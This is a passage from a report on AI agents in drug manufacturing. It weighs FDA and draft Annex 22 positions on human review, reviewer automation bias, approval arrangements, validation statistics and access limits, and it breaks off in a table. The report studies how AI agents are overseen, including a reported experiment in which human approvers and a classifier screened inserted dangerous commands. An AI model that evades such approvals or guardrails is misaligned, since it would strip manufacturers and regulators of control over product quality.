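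Michael Davis, then acting director of FDA's drug centre, later went further than the letter by calling for an expert from the quality unit to clear each output "before it can be acted upon". Health Law Advisor's *FDA Warns Against Over-Reliance on AI*, also carried by National Law Review (2026) on 28 May, quotes him from the trade publication Inside Health Policy. The letter contains neither the word "expert" nor this condition on timing. RAPS (2026) reported in September that Davis had become the centre's permanent director, so his view probably indicates how the centre will proceed, but a remark to the press doesn't bind companies as a regulation would.

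### Does every output need a signature?

Read broadly, the FDA statements require a person to approve everything an agent produces. DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) comes close to this reading. It recommends that a person oversee, review and approve all AI-generated outputs, and says that FDA considers failure to do so a CGMP violation. Morgan Lewis calls human oversight "non-negotiable", but its advice on approval refers to compliance documents, procedures and recommendations.

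Other lawyers read the letter more narrowly. In BioSpace's *FDA's first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*, James Boiani of the law firm Epstein Becker Green says he considers it a traditional enforcement action about missing quality-unit oversight, in which software had replaced people. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson of Hyman, Phelps & McNamara, who doesn't think FDA objects to drafting documents with AI. In her view, the problem was that nobody had reviewed the documents and nobody at the company knew enough to notice the mistakes.

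Suppose the broad reading applies to the invented plant's dryer, and nobody from the quality unit is in the plant until 06:00, when someone approves the 63 °C the agent proposed. The dryer takes five minutes to respond, so the granules are too wet from 02:20 to 06:05, or 225 minutes. With 6 more minutes for the spread in travel times, the gate diverts material for 231 minutes at 0.5 kg a minute, or 115.5 kg. In practice, an operator would stop the dryer or raise the temperature by hand long before that, and could do so without asking the quality unit, even though the agent had proposed the same temperature.

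This comparison supports the narrow reading. Section 211.22(c) requires the quality unit to approve procedures and specifications, whoever wrote them, so the letter adds little to existing law on documents. Neither that section nor section 211.100 requires the unit to approve each adjustment that follows an approved procedure. Section 211.68 lets computers perform production functions and bases the amount of checking on their reliability. The letter's examples of AI use are "development of procedures and specifications".

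The wording is a problem for the narrow reading, though, because FDA wrote "any output" and running a dryer is certainly a CGMP activity. Davis's condition on timing also makes more sense for actions than for documents, since people usually read a procedure before they follow it anyway. FDA could also have a good reason to treat an agent differently from an operator. An operator is trained and can be held responsible, and FDA may want a person in that role when an agent makes the choice.

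Health Law Advisor suggests a compromise in which tools that validation shows to be more reliable require less review. That would be consistent with section 211.68, but FDA hasn't adopted it. The article warns that until FDA does, quality staff have little incentive to review less, because they could be blamed for a violation. Vernessa Pollard, who chairs DLA Piper's FDA practice, told BioSpace that FDA expects companies to validate software and algorithms for their specific GMP uses and to keep a human in the loop. She expects more detailed FDA guidance on AI in manufacturing within one to two years.

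For an agent that works within limits, the dispute is over whether the quality unit can clear an output before the agent produces it. The best precedent is the master record, which two people sign once and operators then follow for hundreds of batches without the signers' further approval. If the quality unit has approved 57 to 64 °C under stated conditions, it has in a sense already cleared 63 °C. But it hasn't reviewed the agent's reasons for choosing 63 °C, and FDA might require that review. The argument for clearing outputs in advance is much stronger if every permitted value is acceptable whatever the agent's reasons. It doesn't work for an investigation report or a new procedure, because nobody can approve a text before it exists.

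In January 2026, Tina Kiang, who directs the division for regulations and guidance in FDA's Office of Pharmaceutical Quality, said that humans are ultimately responsible for decisions based on AI outputs (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing*). Both readings are compatible with this statement. A US plant that relies on the narrow reading should therefore write down why it considers the quality unit's advance approval sufficient, and should be able to switch the agent off if FDA disagrees.

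### Human-in-the-loop in draft Annex 22

In the European draft, clause 3.3 of the PIC/S text applies when a model gives input to an operator's decision and the plant has tested the model less thoroughly because an operator decides. The description of the model's intended use should then include the operator's responsibility, and the plant should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Clause 10.5 requires the plant to keep records of the operator's reviews, which may have to cover every output.

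Sachin Bhandari, in Pharmaceutical Online, describes this as a trade-off in which a plant can test the model less if it monitors the reviewer as part of the process. In his experience, showing that a person reviews consistently is harder than testing software, because most teams have far less practice at it. A subject matter expert must also approve the description of the intended use before acceptance testing begins, so a plant can't wait until a model fails its tests and then add a reviewer on paper to get it accepted.

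Neither clause opens critical work to language models, because both concern only the static, deterministic models that the annex covers.

The European and American positions also differ on who should review. The draft annex refers to an operator, while FDA requires someone from the quality unit. If the invented plant's night operator approves each set point, that could satisfy the annex for a suitable model but would not meet FDA's statement, read literally. A plant that wants individual approval for batches sold in both markets would need someone from the quality unit on the night shift.

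### Four ways to arrange approval

A plant can have a person approve each action, approve limits in advance, approve only exceptions, or review actions afterwards. These options differ mainly in what the person has seen before the agent acts.

| Arrangement | When a person decides | What the person approves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Before every action | One action, with its data | Delay, and approvals given out of habit |
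| Pre-approved limits | Before the agent starts work | Every action the rules permit | A mistake in the limits affects many actions |
| Approval of exceptions | Before any action that the rules don't permit | One exception and its justification | The rules may not recognise an exception |
| Review afterwards | Within a set time after the action | The action, or its reversal | Harm may occur before the review |

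Having a person approve each action is, on paper, the most cautious arrangement and the only one that clearly satisfies the broad reading of FDA's statement, provided that the approver comes from the quality unit. It works as long as the approver has time to examine the data and would notice a mistake. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) recommends audit trails that show reviewers finding and resolving gaps in AI-generated content. This is good advice, because a thousand approvals without a correction could mean either that the agent is excellent or that the reviewers aren't checking its work.

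With pre-approved limits, a few signatures cover many actions. Suppose 15 of the invented plant's 80 daily actions fall under one rule set that stays in force for 120 days. One approval then covers 15 × 120 = 1,800 actions. The signers must confirm that every action the rules permit is acceptable, but not that the agent will choose the best one. If they spend two days on the rule set, they spend less than a minute per action, and they do the work by day with the validation reports in front of them.

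Approval of exceptions usually works alongside pre-approved limits, which are fixed rules that let ordinary actions through and send the rest to a person. The agent shouldn't decide what counts as an exception, since it may overlook one. The plant can also treat a trained model's "undecided" results as exceptions. The PIC/S draft suggests considering such a result when the model's confidence is very low.

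Review after the action is suitable only if people can undo the action and little harm can occur before the review. US food law accepts later review for many records, normally within seven working days. For medicines, the quality unit must approve the production records before release, so later review can never cover the release itself.

### Approval for the three proposals

#### Moving batch A by 14 hours

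The invented plant uses approval of exceptions for this move. The granules would wait 75 hours, and the limit is 72, so the rules reject the proposal and the agent can't carry it out. The head of production planning would have to justify the deviation, and the quality unit would have to approve it in writing.

Waiting for these approvals is less of a problem than it seems at 02:10. The granules reach 72 hours at 13:10, and until then there is no deviation. The quality unit arrives at 06:00 and has more than seven hours to look for stability data or a better slot. On this night it needs neither, because the 8-hour plan passes every rule and goes ahead under the pre-approved limits. The shift leader's acknowledgement of the warning at 02:19 isn't an approval, and the plan would have gone ahead without it.

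A stricter plant could ban such exceptions. But if every other press were occupied until the next day, the plant would have to either compress granules that had waited 75 hours or discard the batch. People should make that decision, using the evidence for this product.

#### Raising the dryer to 63 °C

The plant uses pre-approved limits here. The moisture will exceed its limit within ten minutes, which is too little time for a proper review at night. Rule set DRY-4 permits only validated settings, and the gate still diverts wet granules if the correction fails. An individual signature would add little because the signer would have to rely on the same two sensors and formula.

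This choice is also the most at risk under the broad reading of FDA's statement. The plant therefore keeps the quality unit's review of the moisture model with its approval of the rule set, and can switch the dryer to the conventional controller for batches sold in the US.

#### Putting batch C on hold

The agent may place the hold immediately, and people review it afterwards. If the press makes 2,000 tablets a minute and the agent had to wait 20 minutes for an approval, the plant would produce another 40,000 suspect tablets, which is much worse than a mistaken hold. The shift leader has to respond to the alert within 30 minutes, partly because the agent may have missed something that affects other batches too. The quality unit reviews the hold at 06:00.

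The tablets are neither approved nor rejected while on hold, so the quality unit still makes that decision. Lifting the hold is a reserved action and requires individual approval. Someone from the quality unit reads the second sample's results and the investigation of the first, logs in again and signs with the meaning "approved for further processing". If the agent then adds a new weight result to the record, the record appears as unsigned and batch C stays on hold.

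## Whether reviewers can keep up and catch errors

When someone from the quality unit signs to lift the hold on batch C, the record proves who approved it and when, but not that the person read the second sample's results. The industry mostly takes it for granted that reviewers read the results before signing. *AI Needs Human Oversight To Better GMP Documentation* (Anderson) reports on a panel where Piyush Modi of the drug maker Amneal said that reviewers must catch problems an automated system may miss, but gave no figure for how often they do. *Human-in-the-Loop AI Use in Ongoing Process Verification in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (Romero-Obon, Rouaz-El-Hajoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement for process monitoring, in which operators validate the AI's outputs before the plant acts on them.

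Psychologists call the main problem automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead a reviewer to approve a wrong proposal or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alert. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) attributes the second mistake to people treating the lack of an alert as evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Experiments on checking AI advice

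The experiment closest to a shop floor took place in a Siemens factory in Switzerland in 2021. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had 48 factory workers inspect pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw a quality score from an AI model, and some also saw a heatmap marking the suspicious area. Workers with only the score found 82.0% of the defects, and workers with the heatmap found 93.0%. The AI alone would have found 92.9%, so adding a worker who saw only the score reduced the share of defects found. No group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show how well the workers would have done unaided.

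Workers also trusted the AI too little at times, overruling it when it was right. Those with only the score followed 93.5% of its correct assessments, compared with 98.6% for those with the heatmap.

Radiologists made far more mistakes when they received wrong advice that they thought came from an AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of supposed AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

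Other experiments found a much smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25% before seeing an AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they then switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, and in 29 they corrected a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports automation bias rates of 9.0% in the general public and 3.9% at West Point, the US military academy. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the mammogram results, partly because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right.

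Quality staff who review their own plant's records may do better than most test participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Expertise can't be the whole explanation, though, because the mammogram readers were also experts.

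### Experiments on supervising agents

An agent presents finished work, which can look right even when it isn't. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete small Python programs with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in, they rated their confidence that the program met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

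The instructions had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, so knowing about the risk was not enough. That is a problem for the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), this is the only psychological bias the Act names. Programming skill seems to have helped, as the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and the six beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

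Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a separate experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

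Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with its classifier, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. A shift leader whose name goes into a batch record will probably take more care. But low stakes don't explain the decline during a session, because the stakes stayed the same. One possible cause is that the testers who reached 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Another plausible cause is what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

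### Control rooms and alarm load

*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an older experiment in which people supervising automation detected more failures when it was less reliable. Even then, they detected fewer than when they did the work by hand.

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested AI recommendations in a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Most of the 48 participants were students. In two of three fault scenarios, average reaction times were 61% and 76% shorter for participants with AI support. But these participants scored lower when the researchers interrupted them with questions about the state of the plant. The two groups rated their own awareness about equally, so the AI-supported group apparently didn't notice that it was following the process less closely.

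A reviewer also handles ordinary alarms. ISA-18.2, a widely used alarm-management standard, treats an average of about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable for one operator and about two as the most an operator can manage. More than ten in ten minutes count as a flood. EEMUA 191, a British industry guide, uses similar figures. A failed press at the invented plant that set off thirty alarms within ten minutes would reach three times the flood threshold. These benchmarks help engineers plan the workload, but they don't measure whether operators respond correctly.

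### The review load at the invented plant

Suppose the invented plant's shift leader had to approve every proposal. The agent makes 40 in a 12-hour shift, and each takes six minutes to review:

40 × 6 = 240 minutes out of 720

That is a third of the shift. One proposal every 18 minutes is below the alarm benchmarks, but the shift leader also has to handle alarms. At the acceptable rate of one alarm every ten minutes, the 40 proposals and 72 alarms add up to 112 interruptions, or one every 6.4 minutes. The maximum manageable rate for alarms alone is one every five minutes.

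Six minutes may not be enough for a proper check. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a programming task when they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Scheduling is different, but if a proper check at the plant also took 10.8 minutes, 40 proposals would take 432 minutes, or 60% of the shift. If the shift leader can spare only one hour, each proposal gets 90 seconds.

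Proposals also arrive in clusters. At 02:11 the agent had three, and at six minutes per review, the shift leader would finish the third at 02:29.

With two shifts a day, the agent makes 80 × 365 = 29,200 proposals a year. Suppose that 1% are wrong, a rate that the plant has to establish by testing the agent, and that reviewers catch 70% of the errors:

29,200 × 0.01 = 292 errors

292 × 0.30 = 87.6, or about 88 missed errors

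The table shows how many errors reviewers would miss each year under other assumptions.

| Agent's error rate | Errors a year | Missed if reviewers catch 90% | 70% | 40% | 14% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 29 | 3 | 9 | 18 | 25 |
| 1% | 292 | 29 | 88 | 175 | 251 |
| 5% | 1,460 | 146 | 438 | 876 | 1,256 |

The 40% column is close to the result for hidden programming defects, and the 14% column matches Anthropic's testers. Fixed rules, the diversion gate or a laboratory test may still stop a missed error before it reaches a patient.

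The catch rate probably depends on the error rate, since people pay less attention to a system that is nearly always right. Suppose a better agent reduces the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, and the catch rate falls from 70% to 14% as a result. Missed errors still fall from 88 to 25 a year, but the reviewers now catch only about four errors a year and spend the same 240 minutes a shift on review.

Reviewers also reject correct proposals. If they rejected 6.5% of them, as the Siemens workers who saw only the score did, that would be about 1,900 a year, or five a day.

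### When approval comes too late

Even a perfect reviewer may be too slow. Take another product on the invented plant's dryer, with a moisture limit of 3.0% and a process that takes ten minutes to respond to a change. The moisture is 2.0% and rising by 0.04 percentage points a minute:

(3.0 − 2.0) / 0.04 = 25 minutes until the limit

Someone therefore has to approve the correction within 15 minutes. If approval takes 20 minutes, the correction takes effect after 30 minutes, when the moisture is 3.2% and has been above the limit for five minutes. Allowing six more minutes for the spread in travel times means the gate diverts at least 11 minutes' worth of granules, or 5.5 kg.

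The result depends on how fast the moisture rises. At 0.02 points a minute, 50 minutes remain, and the same approval arrives in good time. At 0.1 points a minute, ten minutes remain, and even an instant approval would barely be soon enough. A 20-minute approval works only if the moisture rises by less than 1.0 / 30, or about 0.033, points a minute.

A plant can use this calculation to decide which actions need pre-approved limits. If approval and process response together take longer than the time left before the process reaches its limit, individual approval can't protect the batch, and people should approve a range in advance if they can validate one. The plant should use a slow approval time in the calculation, not an average one. If approvals usually take ten minutes but one in ten takes 25, one in ten corrections for this product will be late.

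For actions without such limits, the plant needs a safe default while the request is waiting. Doing nothing is safe for batch C, because the tablets stay on hold, and for batch A until its hold time expires at 13:10. It isn't safe for the dryer, where the moisture keeps rising, so the default there is to divert granules once they reach the limit. A lack of response should never count as approval. The invented plant's software alerts a second person after ten minutes and withdraws the dryer request after 15, because by then the readings it was based on are out of date and the correction would come too late.

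### Remedies and the evidence for them

The evidence best supports asking for fewer approvals. Apart from the decline after many requests, Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, so attention is probably only part of the explanation. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that software developers already spread their oversight over several stages by setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. If pre-approved limits cover 34 of the 40 proposals at the invented plant, the shift leader can spend 20 minutes on each of the other six, which takes only 120 minutes in total.

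The review screen should also show data that doesn't come from the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. One participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to a shopping cart, but the cart contained only two of them. For batch A, the screen should therefore show the agent's figure of 69 hours alongside the time the granules were ready, taken from the MES, and the limit from the hold-time specification.

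Better displays don't always lead to better decisions. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display with 12 people, it helped them find errors faster but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people with the old display. Heatmaps helped the Siemens workers, who overruled 96.9% of the AI's mistakes with them and 86.4% without. But in a parallel experiment by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists overruled 50.8% of the mistakes with heatmaps and 57.7% without.

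The screen could hide the agent's proposal until the reviewer has entered an answer. Stein warns that routinely seeing AI output before forming a judgement gradually changes how people review. The pathology experts, who had to answer first, seldom gave up a correct answer. This is encouraging but doesn't prove that answering first was the reason. Rejecting a proposal should also take no more work than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

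Inserting known errors is the most direct way to measure how often reviewers catch them. The invented plant could show reviewers 50 wrong proposals a year, such as one that applies the hold time for the wrong tablet strength. If they catch 35, the measured rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could be from about 56% to 81%. Software must block these proposals even if someone approves them, and the plant must keep them out of the batch record, because a false entry there would be a data-integrity problem. According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), researchers recommend testing people and algorithms together, with the AI performing well, moderately and badly.

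Inserted errors may also keep reviewers alert, though perhaps not for long. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. They did better overall in the second round (51% compared with 28%), after seeing their results from the first, though practice may account for some of the improvement.

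Between tests, the plant can look for changes in how people review. Brice Dreamer, a consultant interviewed in O'Connell's *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, advises managers to investigate when corrections drop to zero or reviews suddenly get shorter. Review time is a better warning sign than the reviewer's confidence, but it's far from conclusive. The Siemens workers took about five seconds per picture with or without the heatmap, yet their accuracy differed considerably between the two conditions.

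The evidence for rotating reviewers is indirect. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites studies showing that people can't sustain effective attention for hours while watching for rare events. This supports shorter turns but doesn't show that rotation catches more errors. Each new reviewer also needs time to learn what is going on, and a night shift with only one qualified reviewer can't rotate.

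The evidence for practising manual operation is also indirect. The students in the simulated formaldehyde plant understood the situation better without AI recommendations, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that operators use the traditional procedures when time permits. The invented plant could have each operator run the dryer by hand for one batch a month, within the approved range. It would need a simulator for faults too dangerous to practise on a real machine. *OperAItor* (2026) provides an open simulator of a chemical process, with 22 alarms and eleven safety functions, though it is meant for testing AI agents.

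### Is a weak reviewer still worth having?

Someone has to be accountable for a decision, and some would say this justifies keeping a reviewer who misses most errors. The law requires named people for several decisions, regardless of how well they spot mistakes. A reviewer who catches 14% of 292 errors a year also stops about 41 of them, and may notice something that no sensor measures, such as clumped granules.

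A weak reviewer may add almost nothing to good automatic checks, though. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier would have allowed. The classifier alone would have stopped 937 of 1,053 commands (89.0%), and adding the testers would have raised that to 943 (89.6%). Review can even make decisions worse. *Putting a human in the loop* describes an experiment in which people who could adjust a recommendation were more willing to use an algorithm and more confident in their predictions, but their predictions were less accurate.

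The more serious risk is that a plant relaxes its other controls because a person signs. Draft Annex 22 allows less testing when an operator makes the decision, which makes sense only if the operator catches errors. If less testing let the invented plant's error rate rise from 1% to 3%, reviewers would have to catch 90% of the errors instead of 70% to keep the number of missed errors at 88.

Accountability also means little if the person had no real chance to check. A shift leader who signs 40 proposals at 90 seconds each can hardly answer for them. The people who approved the rule set had two days and the validation reports, so they are much better placed to answer for what it permits. The plant should keep every signature the law requires, but its risk assessment should credit reviewers only with the detection rate the plant has measured.

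## Testing the agent, limiting its access and controlling changes

The estimate of 88 missed errors a year at the invented plant assumed that 1% of the agent's proposals are wrong. The plant can find the real rate only by testing the agent, and the result holds only while the agent and the process around it stay the same. No test will catch every error, so the plant also has to limit what the agent can do to equipment and records.

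### Guidance on validation

FDA has not published guidance on validating an AI agent in a drug plant. The closest text is FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026), which replaced a version from September 2025. It explicitly covers AI tools, but it applies only to the production of medical devices. FDA's device and biologics centres prepared it and consulted the drug centre. Part 211 requires drug makers to check their production computers, but National Law Review points out that FDA hasn't made clear what validation of AI it would consider adequate.

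A tablet plant can still use FDA's reasoning. FDA recommends assessing each software function separately and considering every reasonably foreseeable failure, even unlikely ones. A function has a high process risk if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. Functions that adjust process parameters "without additional human awareness or review" are generally high process risk, and the agent's dryer correction would be too if FDA's text applied to tablets.

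One of FDA's examples is software that orders materials and delivers them to the production line. The software isn't high-risk if a qualified person checks the materials before use, but it is if it also does that check itself. The example assumes the person would reject the wrong materials.

ISPE (2025) published a 290-page industry guide to AI in July 2025, for use alongside GAMP 5. *New GAMP® Guide Addresses Challenges Posed by AI-Enabled Computerized Systems*, by the guide's leaders (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2025), lists supplier assessment, robustness tests, monitoring with live data and change management among its subjects. The guide also covers dynamic systems, which draft Annex 22 excludes from critical work. A plant could therefore follow the guide closely and still end up with a system that the final annex doesn't allow.

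The draft annex has the most detailed steps. It covers only static, deterministic models but says plants may consider the same principles for generative models in noncritical work.

### From intended use to the test

The PIC/S draft starts with a description of the model's task and of all the inputs it may receive, including rare variations and possible errors. "The agent reschedules batches" would be too vague, so the invented plant writes that after a press failure, the agent proposes a new press and start time for batches of four named products on presses 1 to 5, with at most two presses out of service. If a third press fails, the checking program rejects every proposal and calls a planner.

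Drapeau gives a similar example from deviation handling. An agent that finds and summarises related old cases needs much less evidence than one that determines the probable root cause, even if both use the same model and the same records.

The next step is to set the performance measures and the values the model has to reach. Suppose the invented plant tests the agent's holds on 1,000 past weight samples, 50 of them from bad batches. The agent holds 48 of the 50 bad samples and 19 of the 950 good ones. Its sensitivity (the share of bad samples it catches) is 96%, and its specificity (the share of good samples it lets through) is 98%. Accuracy alone is not very informative when bad batches are rare. The agent's accuracy is 97.9%, but an agent that never held anything would score 95%.

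The criteria may differ between subgroups, such as products, presses or types of defect. The deviation classifier that rated a packaging site's events too low shows why a plant should look at each subgroup separately.

The test data should cover every subgroup, and the plant should verify the correct answers carefully, for example by having several experts label each case independently. The plant also has to justify leaving any case out. The agent is most likely to fail in situations such as a night with three alarms and a missing sensor reading, which may look like bad data.

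Nobody should use the test data to develop the model. If developers take the test cases from an existing pool of data, they should set them aside before training starts, and the people who train the model should never have access to them. The plant logs each access. It also counts how often it has used the data, because developers learn from every failed test. If they adjust the agent until it passes the same 500 cases, the pass mostly shows that they have learned those cases.

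Drapeau objects that a plant can't prove this independence for a language model whose supplier trained it on text that the plant can't inspect. The PIC/S draft partly answers this by also allowing a plant to collect the test data after training has ended. A model that its supplier froze in September can't have been trained on data from a shift in December. This works for the plant's own production data, provided that the supplier hasn't changed the model since.

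Before the test, the plant approves a plan with the criteria, steps and calculations. It has to investigate any failure or departure from the plan, and it keeps the test data with the results. A good result isn't enough to start routine use. In Pharmaceutical Online's *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk*, Arif Azad, who directs engineering validation at Pfizer, says that a company must first define the data sources, model version, review process, exception handling, monitoring and a plan for retiring the tool.

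### Matching the process that the agent replaces

Under the PIC/S draft, acceptance criteria should be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The idea also applies beyond AI. McGhee (2026), in *Innovation and Regulation*, summarises a talk in which Ib Alstrup, a Danish inspector working on both draft annexes, named "no risk increase" as a principle of the revised Annex 11.

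Drapeau notes that most organisations have never measured how often their people make errors. Deviation records don't provide that rate, because they contain only the errors that somebody noticed.

The invented plant therefore reviews 2,000 moves that its planners made in the past year. Software checks each move against the rules in force at the time, and two experts judge what the rules don't cover, such as a needless delay to a scarce medicine. They find 8 wrong moves, or 0.4%. With so few errors, the planners' true error rate could be from about 0.2% to 0.8%, so a cautious plant would aim for 0.2%.

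The same experts should judge the agent's moves, mixed in with the planners' and without names, since people may be stricter with a machine or more trusting. The plant also has to decide whether to count the agent's proposals before or after the checking program rejects the bad ones. Counting them afterwards is fairer when comparing the agent with planners who had the help of the MES's own checks, but the count before rejection shows how much the plant depends on the checking program.

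An average can also hide a change in the kind of error. If the planners' eight mistakes each waste an hour, and the agent makes only four but one sends the wrong strength to packaging, the agent is worse despite its lower error rate. Severe errors need their own criterion, and the human baseline for them is even harder to measure because they are rare.

### How many error-free trials are enough

The draft says only that the test data should be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence". If an agent makes no errors in *n* independent trials, a short calculation gives the highest error rate that is still plausible. With a true error rate *p*, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

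(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

The plant needs 750 error-free trials to show that the agent's error rate is below 0.4%, the planners' measured rate, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A single error in the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the plant would then need about 4,700 trials to show 0.1%. The plant has to allow for this in the test plan, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if it keeps testing after every failure until the numbers look good.

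An agent can easily fail such a test even if its error rate is within the limit. If its true error rate is 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. If a plant insists on zero errors, an agent therefore needs an error rate far below the limit to have a good chance of passing.

The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. At 80 actions a day, 3,000 trials come from about 38 days, and actions on the same day often depend on the same schedule, the same shift notes and the same broken press. Statisticians correct for this with

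effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *m* is the number of trials per day and *r* is the correlation between trials on the same day. Even with a modest *r* of 0.1, the 3,000 trials are worth 3,000 / 8.9, or about 337 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. The plant can't estimate *r* from a test without errors, so it has to assume a value or spread its test cases over more days.

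Rare situations are a bigger problem. If one action in 500 follows a press failure, the 3,000 trials contain about six such actions. Even if the agent gets all six right, the upper bound on its error rate after press failures is 39%. This figure comes from the exact equation because the 3/*n* shortcut is too crude for so few trials. An agent that got every double press failure wrong could still pass the overall test if double failures made up only 0.02% of its work. Waiting for enough real failures would take years, so the plant has to create them.

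### Testing a sequence of actions

The draft's measures suit a model that classifies one image as "accept" or "reject". An agent may instead check a sensor, read the cleaning log, and move one batch to make room for another. Each action changes the conditions for the next, so the plant can't list all the inputs in advance. Six possible actions at each of five steps give 6⁵ = 7,776 paths. Small error rates also compound. If each of five independent steps is right 99% of the time, the whole sequence is right only about 95% of the time.

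There is often more than one correct answer. Batch A could go to press 4 at 10:10 or to press 5 at 10:30, and both might be fine. The plant therefore has to judge the final state by checking whether any batch exceeded its hold time, whether every press was clean, and whether the right people received an alert.

In FDA's device guidance, "scenario testing" means testing sequences of interactions between software and other systems, including users. Testers can do this without a script, which helps them find problems that nobody had thought of. For high-risk functions, FDA suggests scripted tests or a mix of scripted and unscripted tests.

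The plant can simulate thousands of press failures. If a simulated night takes one minute, 3,000 nights take 50 hours. But the tests can only reveal failures caused by conditions the simulator includes. Zhang and colleagues' rescheduling tests left out cleaning between products, so an agent could have done perfectly in them and still have sent batch A to a dirty press. The PIC/S draft also discourages generated test data and calls for full justification of any use. A plant could justify its simulator by running its last 30 real press failures through it and comparing the results with what happened.

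In a replay of a past shift, the agent receives the real readings and alarms from, say, a night last spring and proposes what it would have done. This tests the first decision well, but if the planner moved a batch to press 3 and the agent chooses press 4, there is no record of what would have happened on press 4. The plant can either return to the real history after every decision, which tests each decision but not the sequence, or use the simulator to continue from that point.

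In parallel running, the agent receives live data and writes its proposals to a log while planners run the plant. Because the data are new, this is the best way to get independent test cases for a supplier's model. Collecting 3,000 proposals takes 38 days. If the agent and the planners disagree on 10% of them and an expert needs 15 minutes to judge each disagreement, the expert's work takes 75 hours. The plant also has to check a sample of the proposals on which the agent and the planners agree, because both can be wrong. Since the proposals aren't carried out, parallel running doesn't show how the agent handles the consequences of its own decisions.

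Drapeau suggests adapting a test from sterile manufacturing. In an aseptic process simulation, operators run the whole process with a growth medium in place of the medicine, and the people, room and equipment pass or fail together. The invented plant could run a similar test on a night without production. Testers would disable a press in a copy of the MES, and the agent, the checking program and the shift leader would respond as they normally do. The test would fail if the shift leader never saw the alert, even if the agent found a good slot.

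The invented plant first tests the agent on simulated rare failures, then replays 60 past shifts, and then runs the agent in parallel for 38 days. The agent may then reschedule one press during the day shift, and the plant later extends its permissions.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

Technical limits may soon affect whether regulators allow language models in critical work. Alstrup said in December 2025 that the group revising Annex 22 was considering whether to keep excluding language models from such work, require human oversight, or rely on technical guardrails. EMA later asked experts what evidence would justify such guardrails, and gave validation data, stress tests and failure analyses as examples.

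The invented plant already gives the agent's account only the rights its tasks require, a rule known as least privilege. The agent can read widely but can write only to a queue of proposals for the checking program.

| System | The agent may read | The checking program may change | Only people may change |
|---|---|---|---|
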